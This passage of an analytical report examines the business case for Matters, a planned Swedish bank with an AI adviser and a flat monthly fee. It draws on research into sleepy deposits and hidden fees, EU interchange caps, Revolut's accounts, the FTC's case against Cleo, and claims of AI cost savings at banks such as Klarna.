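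The paper found that about 94% of depositors are asleep in any year. The average bank's mark-up, or profit on deposits after costs, was 0.68 percentage points a year, but would be 0.32 if every depositor were always awake. On deposits of $10,000, that is $68 a year instead of $32. The mark-up rose to 1.27 points in 2023, when US short-term rates were above 5%. Sleepiness accounted for 57% of the value of banks' deposit business in the revised version of the paper (58% in the first version).

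Higher interest rates prompt few inattentive depositors to look for a better account. When short-term rates rise by one percentage point, the share of these "sleeping" depositors falls by 0.4 points, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits*. Banks therefore keep more of the benefit when rates go up, as Swedish banks did in November.

These results support Österström's statement for the industry as well as for individual customers, because they show that banks as a group would earn less if customers paid more attention. Banks with poor service or high costs gain the most from inattention, because they would otherwise lose their customers.

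The figures for a world of fully awake depositors should be treated with caution because they come from a model, not from observation. The model also counts everyone who doesn't switch as asleep, whether they have forgotten about their savings, find switching too troublesome or have decided it isn't worth the effort. For someone with $10,000, the average gain of $36 a year may not be worth an afternoon of filling in forms, so many sleeping depositors could be making a reasonable choice.

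Sleepy deposits also benefit the public by making banks less likely to fail. The researchers estimated that without them, the default probabilities of JP Morgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would be about 10 percentage points higher in normal times and more than 20 points higher during the rate increases of 2022 and 2023. Probabilities of this kind, which financial markets use for pricing, tend to overstate the actual chance of default, but the direction is plausible because a bank is fragile if its customers will all leave for a slightly better rate.

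### When mistakes cost the bank money

A bank loses nothing when a customer ignores a savings rate, but it can lose a great deal when a customer borrows too much. Suppose a bank lends 10,000 kronor for a year, pays 3% to fund the loan and loses 7,000 kronor if the borrower defaults. The figures below are illustrative.

| Borrower | Interest rate | Chance of default | Expected profit before running costs |
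|---|---|---|---|
| Compares offers and has room in the budget | 8% | 1% | 425 kronor |
| Accepts an expensive loan but can afford it | 15% | 5% | 790 kronor |
| Has several other loans | 15% | 10% | 380 kronor |
| Can barely make the payments | 15% | 15% | −30 kronor |

The most profitable borrower is one who overpays but keeps up with repayments. Profit falls as the borrower's finances get worse, and in this example it disappears when the chance of default reaches about 15%. Österström's statement is therefore true of customers who overpay, but not of those whose finances collapse. A bank that lends its own money has more reason to keep its customers solvent than a broker such as Sambla, which is paid when the customer signs.

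A household that fails to negotiate its mortgage rate pays its bank more every month without becoming much more likely to default. Habbe reports from Finansinspektionen's data that in June 2026 the lowest average variable mortgage rate among Swedish lenders was 2.54% and the highest 2.81%. On a loan of two million kronor, the difference is over 5,300 kronor a year. Habbe's *Swish får konkurrens* (2026) describes a Danish journalist who refused her bank's offer of 4%, changed banks twice in a year and ended at 2.95%, saving the equivalent of about 25,000 Swedish kronor a year. Her old bank would have earned more if she had accepted its first offer.

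Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?*, examined whether lenders deliberately seek out customers who make mistakes, using the terms and design of more than 1.3 million American credit card offers. They recorded the prices, where each term appeared, the size of the type and the difficulty of the language. Card companies hid the unattractive terms, such as late fees, fees for exceeding the credit limit and the high interest rate after a default. The offers that hid the most and relied most on later charges went more often to less-educated people, who also received lower introductory rates. Offers for air-miles cards went mainly to the most educated people and relied much less on such charges.

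Ru and Schoar tested an innocent explanation for part of this pattern, which is that less-educated customers may default more often and late fees could be a way of charging for that risk. Their test relied on US states making unemployment insurance more generous at different times. Better insurance makes customers who lose their jobs less likely to default, so the fees should have fallen if they were payment for risk. Instead, card companies relied more heavily on late and hidden charges when their customers were better protected.

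That result fits a borrower who overpays but doesn't default. Hidden fees can push a customer into default, and that risk limits how much a lender can use them. When the government reduces the risk, lenders can hide more fees. According to NBER's summary of the study, card companies also hid more when their own funding became more expensive.

The study shows what card companies offered, which is strong evidence of how they expected to make money, but it does not measure how much profit each customer eventually produced. Education is also only a rough stand-in for financial skill. American card terms differ from Swedish ones, so the size of the effect may be different in Sweden, but the mechanism probably applies wherever a lender can charge for late payment and knows something about who pays late.

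### Why an honest price may not win customers

If careless customers overpay, an honest bank can still fail to win their business by telling them so. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why this can happen even when there are many competitors and advertising is free.

Their introductory example is a hotel room that costs $100 to provide. The hotel sells it for $80 because guests also spend $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service that they didn't consider when booking. A rival advertises a room for $100 with free extras and warns guests about the first hotel's charges. But a guest who has heard the warning can bring a mobile phone and take a taxi. If she would pay $10 to avoid that inconvenience, staying at the first hotel is equivalent to paying $90, so she chooses it over the rival.

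The same thing can happen with bank accounts. Suppose an account costs 100 a year to run. Half the customers are careless and pay 200 a year in avoidable fees, while the other half are careful and pay none. The bank collects an average of 100 per customer, so competition can push the price of the account itself down to zero. Then a new bank enters the market, openly charging 100 a year with no hidden fees.

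Careful customers have no reason to join the new bank, since they pay nothing where they are. Careless customers would save 100 by moving, but they don't expect to pay fees at their current bank, so its free account looks cheaper. The new bank could teach them how the fees work. But once they know, they can avoid the fees and keep the free account, which saves them 200 instead of 100. The new bank has then spent money teaching them without gaining a customer. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

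The free bank has no reason to teach careless customers either. It earns 100 from each careless customer and loses 100 on each careful one, so every customer it educates costs it 200. Careless customers are therefore paying for the careful ones' free accounts.

The Gabaix and Laibson model fully supports Österström's claim for individual customers, but not for the industry as a whole, where gains and losses cancel and banks' total profit is zero. In the general version of the model, total profit depends on how strongly banks compete, not on how many customers are careless. Egan and colleagues reached the opposite result for deposits because their sleeping customers don't compare banks at all, while Gabaix and Laibson's careless customers compare advertised prices. Banks can therefore keep what they earn from people who never switch, but competition tends to make them use income from hidden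 fees to offer everyone free accounts.

#### The effort of avoiding fees

The result depends on how much trouble it is to avoid a fee. A customer may have to read the terms, remember due dates and move money in time. If this effort is worth less than 100 a year to someone who understands the fees, the free account remains the better choice. In general, hidden fees survive if

effort < share of careless customers × avoidable fees,

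which here is 0.5 × 200 = 100. If avoiding the fees is more trouble than that, the model predicts that banks will advertise their fees and set them just low enough that nobody bothers to avoid them. Every customer then pays 100 in total. The new bank with its flat fee would be as cheap as the others, but no cheaper.

Education can also change the market if it reaches enough people. With fewer careless customers, the old banks collect less in fees and have to charge for the account. The next table assumes that avoiding the fees takes effort worth 20 a year.

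| Share of careless customers | Price of the account with hidden fees | Careful customer's total cost, including effort | Price at the open bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 25% | 50 | 70 | 100 |
| 10% | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 90 | 110 | 100 |

The open bank becomes competitive only when the share of careless customers has fallen to 10%. Below that, hiding fees is no longer worthwhile, and the old banks would advertise their charges too. One bank that educates its own customers is unlikely to lower the share that far across the whole market, and its competitors would benefit without paying for the education.

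People do learn by themselves. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that customers pay less in such bank fees the longer they have had an account. But young customers keep arriving, people forget, and banks invent new fees. Gabaix and Laibson also cite a British survey from around 2000 in which half the respondents knew nothing about what their bank charged for common services.

### What this means for Matters

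The model suggests that a free bank may become more attractive when an AI adviser makes its fees easy to avoid, which would be awkward for Matters. This inference is the author's, not the company's or the economists'. An AI adviser is meant to make good financial decisions easy. If it warns customers before a fee falls due, or moves the money for them, avoiding fees takes less effort. In the example, a drop in effort from 20 to 2 would let hidden fees survive until only 1% of customers were careless, instead of 10%.

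In Sweden the deposit margin would probably matter more than fees. A good adviser would tell a customer to keep enough for the month's bills in an ordinary account and move the rest to a niche bank with a better rate. The customer could do this without a current account at Matters, using a free salary account at a big bank and a savings account elsewhere.

Such advice could eventually undermine the free account. *AI kan ge bankkunden makt över sparräntan* (Andersen, 2026) describes a possible future in which AI agents move customers' money to get the best rate, forcing banks to pay more for deposits that are now cheap. Banks would then have less to spend on free accounts and might have to charge openly, which would help a company with a flat fee. But Matters would have to survive until then, and most of the change would have to come from AI agents it does not sell.

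The simplest good reply to the pessimistic inference is that many people dislike having to think about their bank. The model accounts for the effort of avoiding fees, but it assumes that customers who understand the fees will manage to avoid them. Someone with small children and two jobs may know exactly how the late fee works and still pay it. If that customer expects to keep paying more than 100 of the 200 in fees, the flat price of 100 is cheaper. Others would pay extra for a predictable bill, even if they could save money by being careful. Matters could build a business serving only these two groups.

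Swedish banks also compete less fiercely than the banks in the example. Seven banks provide more than 80% of lending to the public, and Finansinspektionen's consumer protection economist, Moa Langemark, told the press that the banks' profits show "a margin" that active customers can claim a share of. If the old banks kept a profit of 40 per customer, their account would cost 40 instead of nothing, and the open bank would win informed customers who valued avoiding the fees at more than 60, instead of 100. It is uncertain how much room this leaves for a newcomer, because part of the banks' reported profit comes from business customers and the banks' owners need some return on their capital.

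The most promising reply is that the curse of debiasing applies to lessons customers can take with them when they leave, but advice that depends on reading their accounts every day ends with the subscription. A careless customer who pays 200 in fees at a free bank would gain from an adviser that costs 100 and prevents all of those fees, as long as the old habits would return without it. On this view, customers pay Matters mainly for constant monitoring, so it could also sell the service to people who keep their accounts elsewhere.

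Matters' advice would have to be better than what other companies give away. A big bank has little reason to offer an adviser that tells people to move their savings, but a niche bank looking for deposits does, and so does a general-purpose AI company that earns nothing from deposits. If one of them offers similar help for free, customers can combine it with a free account and pay no subscription.

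Most people rarely change banks, so those who join Matters are likely to be among the few who compare offers. *Diverging Paths in Banks Business Models* describes a similar division in the United States, where banks that pay high rates operate mainly online and attract less loyal depositors, while low-rate banks keep the others. Matters' first customers would probably be easier to win than the average person and quicker to leave. They would also probably have fewer mistakes for an adviser to correct. The people who could gain most from its help may never look for a new bank.

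## How a flat monthly fee with returned card and currency fees would work

Matters has not announced a price, but an outsider can estimate how much customers would get back in card and currency fees, because EU law caps the card fee and banks publish what they charge to exchange currency. For most people the amount is small. The monthly fee would have to pay for nearly everything else, unless Matters keeps the interest it earns on deposits.

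### From the shop to the bank

Suppose a customer buys groceries for 500 kronor with a debit card.

1. The shop's terminal sends the payment request to the acquirer, the company that handles card payments for the shop.
2. The acquirer passes the request through a card scheme, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer. The issuer is the bank or e-money institution that gave the customer the card.
3. The issuer checks the balance, looks for signs of fraud, approves the payment and takes 500 kronor from the customer's account.
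4. The issuer pays the acquirer 499 kronor and keeps 1 krona, which is the interchange fee.
5. The acquirer deducts its own charge and pays the shop the rest. If the charge is 3 kronor (an assumed figure), the shop receives 497.

The 3 kronor cover the interchange fee, the fees the card scheme charges the acquirer, and the acquirer's costs and profit. Matters can return only the part that reaches the issuer, which here is 1 krona, although Dina describes the plan as returning the "card charges paid by shops".

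That krona is also the most the issuer may receive. *Regulation (EU) 2015/751* (2015) caps interchange at 0.2% of the purchase for consumer debit cards and 0.3% for consumer credit cards, and countries may set lower limits for domestic payments. Prepaid cards that hold e-money count as debit cards, so Matters would face the same cap with an e-money licence as with a bank licence. A card that collects a month's purchases into one later payment counts as a credit card, even if it charges no interest. Matters could earn 0.3% on such a card, but it would be lending its customers money for up to a month.

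EU lawmakers capped interchange fees because card schemes were competing for banks by raising these fees, which shops had to pay. The caps are based on a "merchant indifference test", which estimates the fee at which a shop would be equally happy to take a card or cash. Bonuses and marketing payments from a card scheme to an issuer also count towards the cap, minus the fees the issuer pays the scheme. Matters therefore can't negotiate a large bonus from Visa or Mastercard and pass it on as extra cashback.

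The interchange caps don't cover business cards, cash withdrawals, or cards from schemes that deal directly with both the shop and the cardholder. Revolut's *Metal for kr 189.99 per month*, the Swedish page for one of its paid plans, advertises 0.8% cashback on Revolut Pro, an account for freelancers. That is four times the cap for a consumer debit card, so a consumer bank could not match it from interchange alone. The exemption for business cards probably helps Revolut pay for it.

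Bank transfers and direct debits generate no interchange, so a customer's rent, mortgage and Swish payments would earn no card cashback, even though they may make up most of the household budget.

Shops include card costs in the prices everyone pays, so customers who receive cashback are partly getting their own money back. The rest comes from other shoppers, including people who pay in cash.

### The currency mark-up

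Visa sets a daily wholesale exchange rate for converting a Swedish customer's euro payments into kronor, and the customer's bank adds its mark-up (Financial IT, *Finom Launches Metal Premium Business Card Built to Pay for Itself*).

Swedbank's *Bankkort Mastercard* page lists a currency mark-up of 1.65%. At an illustrative rate of 11 kronor to the euro, a €100 hotel room costs 1,100 kronor, and the mark-up adds about 18 kronor. The interchange fee on the same payment is at most 2.20 kronor. Interchange caps do not limit the mark-up, so a bank can earn much more from a purchase abroad than from one at home.

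Matters could return this fee by leaving out the mark-up, or by charging 18 kronor and paying it back later. The customer would pay the same in the end, but only the repayment would look like a reward. Neither would save money for a customer who already has a card without a mark-up.

Shops and cash machines abroad sometimes offer to charge a Swedish card in kronor. If the customer accepts, the shop's payment provider converts the money at its own rate and the bank doesn't receive the mark-up, so Matters would have nothing to return. An adviser could save travellers money by telling them to choose the local currency.

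### What the customer would pay

The customer's cost can be written as:

**net monthly cost = flat fee − interchange rate × card spending − mark-up × foreign spending**

The examples below compare Matters with a free account that charges the same currency mark-up and keeps both the mark-up and the interchange. They assume that Matters returns both fees in full, debit card interchange is at the 0.2% cap, the mark-up is 2%, and the card total includes foreign spending.

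A customer who spends 15,000 kronor a month by card gets back 30 kronor of interchange. If 2,000 kronor of that spending is in foreign currency, the customer also gets back 40 kronor of currency mark-up. The total is 70 kronor, so the rest of the service, mainly the AI adviser, has to justify any fee above that.

The next table adds a low and a high spender. The 99-kronor fee in the last column is an assumption.

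| Customer | Card spending | Of which foreign | Interchange returned | Mark-up returned | Total returned | Net cost at a fee of 99 kronor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low spender | 5,000 | 250 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 84 |
| Middle spender | 15,000 | 2,000 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 29 |
| High spender | 30,000 | 8,000 | 60 | 160 | 220 | −121 |

The high spender makes 121 kronor a month from the account, and most of the difference comes from travel. A customer who never pays in foreign currency would have to spend 49,500 kronor a month by card to recover a 99-kronor fee.

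Few Swedish accounts are entirely free, which helps Matters. Swedbank charges 300 kronor a year for its debit card, or 25 kronor a month. Handelsbanken's *Our basic offering* listed a package with a card and online banking at 25 kronor a month in March 2025. The middle spender would save the 25-kronor charge and 33 kronor of mark-up, at Swedbank's actual rate, by leaving Swedbank's card. Adding 30 kronor of interchange brings the break-even fee to 88 kronor, up from 70.

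Some customers already pay much more. Revolut's Metal plan costs 189.99 kronor a month in Sweden, but that includes purchase insurance, subscriptions from other companies and accounts for up to five children. Customers can estimate what those would cost separately, but an adviser's help is harder to value in advance.

Österström told Dina that the goal is a bank that makes "financial wellbeing available to anyone". The proposed price structure fits that goal poorly, because a flat fee takes a larger share of a small budget and cashback goes mostly to people who spend and travel a lot. A low spender could still save money overall if the adviser prevented one 100-kronor late fee a month.

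### What Revolut's accounts suggest

Revolut shows how much income a bank would give up by returning these fees. Its income was £4.5 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

| Source of income | Amount in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | £1,004 million | 22.2% |
| Interest | £974 million | 21.6% |
| Subscriptions | £708 million | 15.7% |
| Wealth products, such as share trading | £663 million | 14.7% |
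| Currency exchange | £606 million | 13.4% |
| Other, including rewards programmes | £560 million | 12.4% |

Card payments and currency exchange together brought Revolut £1.61 billion, or 36% of the total. Its profit before tax was £1.71 billion. If it had returned all its card and currency income and nothing else had changed, about £104 million of that profit would have been left.

This calculation is rough because business customers account for 16% of Revolut's total income, and cheaper payments might have attracted more users. Revolut also already gives some money back through reward points, and redeemed points cost it £123 million, equivalent to 12% of its card income. Matters is promising to return a much larger share.

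To replace the £1.61 billion, Revolut would have needed about £2.20 more a month from each retail customer, using the average of its customer numbers at the start and end of the year. Revolut's subscriptions bring in only about £1 a month per retail customer, which suggests that most people use the free plan. Many of them would probably leave if Revolut began to charge them, even though £2.20 a month is not much for a useful bank account.

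There is good evidence that a minority of customers will pay for banking. Revolut's subscription income grew by 67% in 2025, and its number of customers on paid plans grew by 42%. Revolut attributes part of that growth to benefits from partners, whereas Matters would mainly sell advice, so the figures are stronger evidence for paid banking in general than for this product.

Interest could make Matters' plan easier to afford. Revolut earned about 84% of its interest income by placing customers' money with banks or in securities, and only 16% by lending to customers. Matters has not promised to return the margin it earns on deposits. If a customer left 20,000 kronor in an account without interest, Matters could earn about 33 kronor a month at the Riksbank's 2% rate, more than the 30 kronor of interchange it would return to the middle spender. If it kept this income, it would still benefit when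 customers left their savings in accounts that paid no interest.

### What the monthly fee must cover

A bank that returns its card income still has to pay to run the card service. Card schemes charge issuers for using their networks, and other companies may charge for processing the payments. Revolut spent £419 million on processing and settlement in 2025, equal to 42 pence for every pound of card income. Some of that was for transfers and other services, so cards alone cost less.

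Revolut Bank's *Quarterly Financial Report* covers Revolut's bank in the EU, where the consumer card caps apply. In 2025 the bank received €1.94 billion in fees and commissions and paid out €440 million, or 23 cents per euro received. These totals include many services besides cards.

If the 42% ratio applied to Matters, the middle spender's 30 kronor of interchange would come with about 13 kronor of costs. It isn't clear from the announcement whether Matters will deduct these costs before returning the fee. The customer would receive about 17 kronor if it does and 30 if it doesn't.

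Fraud is another cost, since a card issuer normally has to refund payments the customer did not authorise. Banks must also verify customers' identities and watch for money laundering. At Revolut, more than a third of staff, over 4,000 people, work on preventing financial crime. Its risk and compliance staff grew by 42% in 2025, while its average headcount grew by 10%. Matters is far smaller, but it will need a basic version of these checks before it has many subscribers to share the cost.

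The AI adviser adds a cost that an ordinary account does not have. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. Suppose the adviser reads 20,000 tokens of account history once a day, at 20 kronor per million tokens. Each reading would cost 0.40 kronor, which comes to 12 kronor a month. If the customer also asked ten questions a day and the adviser reread the history each time, that would add 120 kronor a month. Matters could reduce the cost by storing a summary of the history or using a cheaper model.

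The next table puts the costs together for the middle spender. All the figures are illustrative, except that the processing cost follows Revolut's ratio.

| Item | Kronor per month |
|---|---|
| Monthly fee | 99 |
| Interchange and mark-up received | 70 |
| Cashback paid to the customer | −70 |
| Card schemes and processing | −13 |
| Fraud losses, at 0.02% of card spending | −3 |
| AI computing | −12 |
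| Customer support, identity checks and the physical card | −10 |
| Left for staff, compliance systems and marketing | 61 |

The earlier estimate of the present team's cost was $1.4 million a year, or about 13.3 million kronor at 9.5 kronor to the dollar. Matters would need roughly 18,000 customers like this one to cover it. If the fee were 50 kronor lower, at 49 kronor, each customer would leave only 11 kronor a month and Matters would need about 101,000 customers. AI might reduce some staff costs, but a licensed bank would need more people than the company has now.

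Matters would also have to pay to attract customers. Revolut spent £529 million on advertising and marketing in 2025 and gained 16 million new retail customers, or about £33 each (410 kronor at 12.5 kronor to the pound). Matters would need nearly seven months to earn that back at 61 kronor a month, before paying any staff. An unknown bank could easily have to spend more per customer, although Revolut's figure includes sponsorship and advertising aimed at businesses.

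### Whether the flat fee puts the bank on the customer's side

The main advantage of returning fees is that it removes a reason for the bank to encourage spending abroad or keep quiet about cheaper ways to pay. A bank that charges 1.65% for currency exchange makes 165 kronor when a customer spends an extra 10,000 kronor on a trip, while a bank that returns the mark-up gives that money back.

Matters might prefer customers to use their cards less. If it returned all the interchange and paid the processing costs itself, it would lose a little money on every purchase. In the example, Matters would keep 46 kronor a month from the high spender after costs, compared with 61 from the middle spender and 72 from the low spender. It would therefore earn the most from the customers who receive the least cashback. This incentive fits well with an adviser that helps people spend less.

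#### Subscribers who stop using the service

A subscription is most profitable when the customer pays but doesn't use the service. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied this using three years of records for 7,752 members at three American health clubs. The records showed which contract each member chose and how often they came.

Members with a monthly fee of more than $70 visited 4.3 times a month on average and paid over $17 per visit, though they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 per visit. Choosing the wrong contract cost them an average of about $600 over their membership. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled, and an average of 2.3 full months passed between the last visit and the cancellation, at a cost of $187.

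The researchers favor the explanation that members expected to exercise more, and to cancel sooner, than they did. Some may also have chosen the flat fee to encourage themselves to go, since each extra visit was free. A flat fee would help Matters' customers in the same way, because they could ask the adviser a question without worrying about the price.

People are less likely to forget a bank account than a gym membership, because most have to pay for things every week. A customer who received a salary and paid bills through Matters would be using at least part of the service. Subscribers are more likely to forget they are paying if they joined for the adviser and kept their main account elsewhere. In the cost example, Matters would keep about 89 kronor a month, instead of 61, from a subscriber who stopped using both the card and the adviser.

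Matters could limit this problem by pausing the fee after a month without activity, or by showing each customer how much the adviser has saved them and how much they have paid in fees. It has announced neither. A useful test would be for a customer who gets little from Matters to ask the adviser which subscriptions to cancel, and see whether it lists Matters' own fee.

Under a flat fee, a company also earns more by spending less on each customer. Matters could use a cheaper AI model, limit the number of questions or make it hard to reach a person. A conventional bank has the same incentive to cut customer service, but an AI adviser's computing costs rise directly with use, so the customers who rely on it most could be the least profitable. Competition would restrain Matters only if customers could tell good financial advice from bad, which is often difficult until years later.

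#### How strongly cashback encourages spending

Cashback rises with spending, while the adviser is supposed to help people spend less, but the cashback is so small that it gives people little reason to spend more. If the middle spender cut card purchases by 10%, all from domestic purchases, they would save 1,500 kronor and lose 3 kronor of cashback at the 0.2% rate.

The way Matters presents cashback could affect spending more than the amount does. A reward message after every purchase might make spending feel like progress, even when the reward is 40 öre on a 200-kronor lunch. The European Union's regulation notes that bonuses and rebates can steer consumers towards particular cards, though that concerns how people pay, not how much they buy. Matters could avoid most of the problem by paying the cashback once a month, straight into savings.

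If Matters returned both a 2% currency mark-up and 0.2% interchange, a customer would get back 22 kronor on a 1,000-kronor purchase abroad, but 20 of those would be the mark-up Matters had added. Calling the whole sum a reward could make foreign purchases look cheaper than they are. Not charging the mark-up would be simpler and more honest.

### Cleo and the fees on top of a subscription

A subscription improves a company's incentives only if the company doesn't also charge profitable fees. Cleo AI, whose American personal finance app offers small cash advances, is a cautionary example. In March 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the company over how it sold the advances.

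The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) describes two Cleo plans, Plus at $5.99 a month and Builder at $14.99. Cleo advertised advances of up to $250 for Plus customers but limited first-time users to $100. According to the complaint, people nearly always learned how much they could borrow only after they had subscribed and paid, and almost nobody received close to the advertised amount.

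Cleo also advertised money "today" or "instantly". The FTC alleged that customers had to pay an extra $3.99 to $9.99 to get it that quickly, and that even then it could arrive the next day. These express fees at times made up more than a third of Cleo's annual revenue. One customer complained of paying a $3.99 express fee and a $5.99 subscription in connection with a $25 advance. Together, the two charges were about 40% of the amount borrowed.

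According to the complaint, until at least late 2023 customers also could not cancel their subscription while they owed money on an advance. The people least able to repay therefore had to keep paying the monthly fee. If that is accurate, Cleo earned more from customers in financial trouble, despite charging a flat fee.

Cleo agreed to pay $17 million, which the FTC said would go towards refunds. The proposed order would require clear terms, customers' express consent to subscription charges and a simple way to cancel. In July 2026, the FTC still listed the case as pending on its case page.

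Cleo called the allegations false in a statement reported in PYMNTS's *Cleo AI Settles $17 Million FTC ‘Fast Money’ Case*. The company said its advertisements made clear that the amount depended on eligibility. It also said customers knew faster payment was an optional extra, and it disputed the claim about cancellation. Its general counsel, Colin Jones, denied any wrongdoing and said Cleo was confident it would have won in court but had settled to focus on its business.

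Matters has not announced cash advances, and EU consumer law would protect its customers. But a young company whose monthly fee did not cover its costs would be under pressure to find other income, and customers who urgently need money are the easiest to charge. The terms of its first product should show whether it could charge them extra. To guard against this, the terms would need to list every charge beyond the monthly fee and let customers cancel the subscription even while they owe the company money.

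## What makes a bank AI-native

Tech.eu and Dina both call Matters an AI-native bank in their headlines. The phrase suggests a bank that works differently from others and perhaps costs less to run, which would help explain how it could rely on a flat fee for income. But no law defines the term, and companies use it as they like. Tech.eu switches to "AI-powered" in the sentence below its headline, apparently meaning the same thing. In a short introduction for job seekers, Matters promises "the next generation of banking" and doesn't mention AI, though the text may have been written before the company settled on its message.

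Larger banks are no more precise. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, recommend scepticism about banks' claims to have adopted AI, because the claims lack a clear definition and nobody has a good way to measure the return on the money spent.

### Four uses of the term

People call a bank AI-native, or something similar, when it has at least one of the following:

- **An AI feature in an ordinary app.** The bank works as before, and a chatbot or search tool sits on top.
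- **AI as the main way customers deal with the bank.** They type or say what they want instead of looking for the right screen.
- **AI doing most of the internal work.** Software answers complaints, checks documents and writes code, and the bank employs fewer people.
- **Access for customers' own AI agents.** An AI agent is software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The bank accepts instructions from an agent that another company runs for the customer.

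A bank can have any of these without the others. One bank might use AI for its internal work without customers ever noticing, except perhaps in the price. Another could have an excellent chat interface but as many employees as its competitors.

One way to test whether a bank is AI-native is to imagine that its language model stops working for a week and list what customers and staff could no longer do. The test has to be limited to language models because banks have used older kinds of machine learning for decades to spot fraud and score loan applicants, and many conventional banks would have to stop approving card payments without those systems. If they counted, almost every large bank would be AI-native.

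The test shows how much a bank depends on a model, but past a certain point more dependence is a fault. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to plan for the failure of technology they depend on. A well-run bank should still be able to process its customers' rent payments while its chatbot is down.

### What the banks have actually launched

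*Fifth Third injects AI into its mobile app* (Crosman, 2026) reports that Fifth Third, a bank in Cincinnati, has launched a navigation aid that helps customers get to what they need in fewer steps. Sambla's assistant Sam is a similar addition to an existing service.

The British neobank Starling has gone further in stages. It launched a tool for asking questions about spending in June 2025 and one for checking suspicious messages and listings that October, both running on Google's Gemini, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Those tools only read data and respond. Starling Assistant, launched in March 2026, can also set savings goals and organise bill payments when a customer asks by voice or text, according to Banking Exchange's *Starling Launches UK’s First Agentic AI Banking Assistant*. Starling added it to an app that customers already used.

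Ryt Bank in Malaysia comes closer to using AI as its main interface. The conglomerate YTL and the Singapore technology company Sea opened it to the public in August 2025. A customer can write "pay my electricity bill" instead of filling in a form. According to the bank's engineers, one component screens out unsafe requests, a second works out what the customer wants, a third prepares the payment and a fourth answers general questions. The language model only prepares the payment. Conventional software with fixed rules checks it, then carries it out once the customer confirms.

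Since 25 August 2026, customers of Scalable Capital, a German bank and investment platform, have been able to connect ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to a brokerage account and trade with real money, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* (2026). It was the first bank in Europe to allow this. Two American brokers have been more cautious: Robinhood confines the AI to a separate account, and Interactive Brokers lets it advise but not trade. A third, Public, built its own agent.

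Anne Boden, who founded Starling, is reportedly working on an AI-focused bank called Lockwood. Despite its title, PYMNTS's *Starling Founder Launches Agentic AI-Focused Bank Lockwood* (2026) opens by describing a founder embarking on a venture, so Lockwood should be treated as announced, not launched, for now. Boden has built a licensed bank before, which makes the plan more credible than most, but her record doesn't show what would stop working if Lockwood's AI model failed.

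| Company | Status | What would stop without the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Third | Guide launched by June 2026 | A shortcut through the app |
| Starling | Assistant launched March 2026 | Spoken and written requests, but not the account behind them |
| Ryt Bank | Open since August 2025 | The main way the bank wants customers to give instructions; deposits would be unaffected |
| Scalable Capital | Outside assistants since August 2026 | Trading through those assistants, but not the brokerage account |
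| Lockwood | Announced | Unknown |
| Matters | Announced | The adviser, as far as the public plan goes |

Dina says Matters' adviser would help customers spend more carefully and save more, but does not say whether it would make payments, replace the app's menus or do the work of bank staff. On that description, if the adviser failed, the bank would still work, but customers would lose most of what they were paying for. They would be left with some cashback and a current account much like others. Until the company says more, "a bank with an AI adviser" is therefore a more accurate description than "AI-native bank".

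### Whether AI makes a cheap bank possible

The best reason to care about the label is cost. If AI did most of a bank's internal work, the bank might serve customers cheaply enough to need only a modest monthly fee from each. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, has published unusually specific figures on one part of that work, customer service.

In February 2024 Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of its customer-service chats. The company estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and would add $40 million to profit that year. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11, and came back with the same problem 25% less often.

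These figures do not fit together well. Split among 700 people, 2.3 million conversations a month is about 3,300 each. At 11 minutes per conversation, that would take each person 600 hours, nearly four times a normal working month. Perhaps the human agents had been handling several chats at once, the 11 minutes included waiting, or many of the new conversations were short questions that nobody would have taken to a person. The 700 was Klarna's estimate of the equivalent number of workers, not a count of people who had left.

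Klarna partly changed course in May 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. It began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The new staff had a limited role and the AI assistant's share of the work kept growing, although press reports often present the change as Klarna giving up on AI. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million.

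For a flat-fee bank, the saving per customer matters more than the total. Klarna had about 114 million active customers in late 2025. Even if it saved the whole $60 million in a single year, that is 53 cents per customer, or roughly 5 kronor at 9.5 kronor to the dollar. People probably contact their everyday bank more often than they contact Klarna, so Matters could save more per customer. But even ten times as much would be only about 4 kronor a month.

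The larger saving would be in staff who never deal with customers. In the earlier cost example, with a fee of 99 kronor, Matters kept 61 kronor a month from each customer and needed about 18,000 customers to pay for its present team of 14. If AI halved the 10 kronor a month spent per customer on support, identity checks and the card, Matters would need about 17,000 customers. But if it had to employ 28 people to do the same work without AI, it would need more than 36,000. Avoiding those 14 extra salaries would therefore save far more than a cheaper helpdesk. This saving is also most valuable at the start, when a bank has few customers to share the cost of its staff.

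Old banks can make the same savings. Lloyds, one of Britain's largest banks, plans to use AI to cut £2 billion of costs (Norman, 2026, *‘It’s going to impact work’*), or about £70 for each of its roughly 28 million customers. That figure is a target and includes business banking, so the comparison with Klarna's 53 cents is crude, but it suggests that most of the savings are outside support chat. Starling is cutting 130 roles in a reorganisation that relies partly on AI (Norman, 2026, *UK fintech Starling to axe 130 roles in AI-powered simplification drive*). A startup has the advantage of no old systems to replace and no one to lay off. But if every bank becomes cheaper to run, competition will push prices down and Matters will have to be cheaper still.

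#### What AI does not make cheaper

Capital requirements depend on a bank's balance sheet, so employing fewer people doesn't reduce them. The bank with 100,000 customers in the earlier example needed at least €9 million, or €90 per customer. Assuming its investors expected a return of 10% a year, that capital would cost €9 per customer annually. At 11 kronor to the euro, this is about 8 kronor a month, twice the generous estimate of what AI would save on support. A bank can cover this cost from the interest it earns on deposits, but only if it keeps some of that interest.

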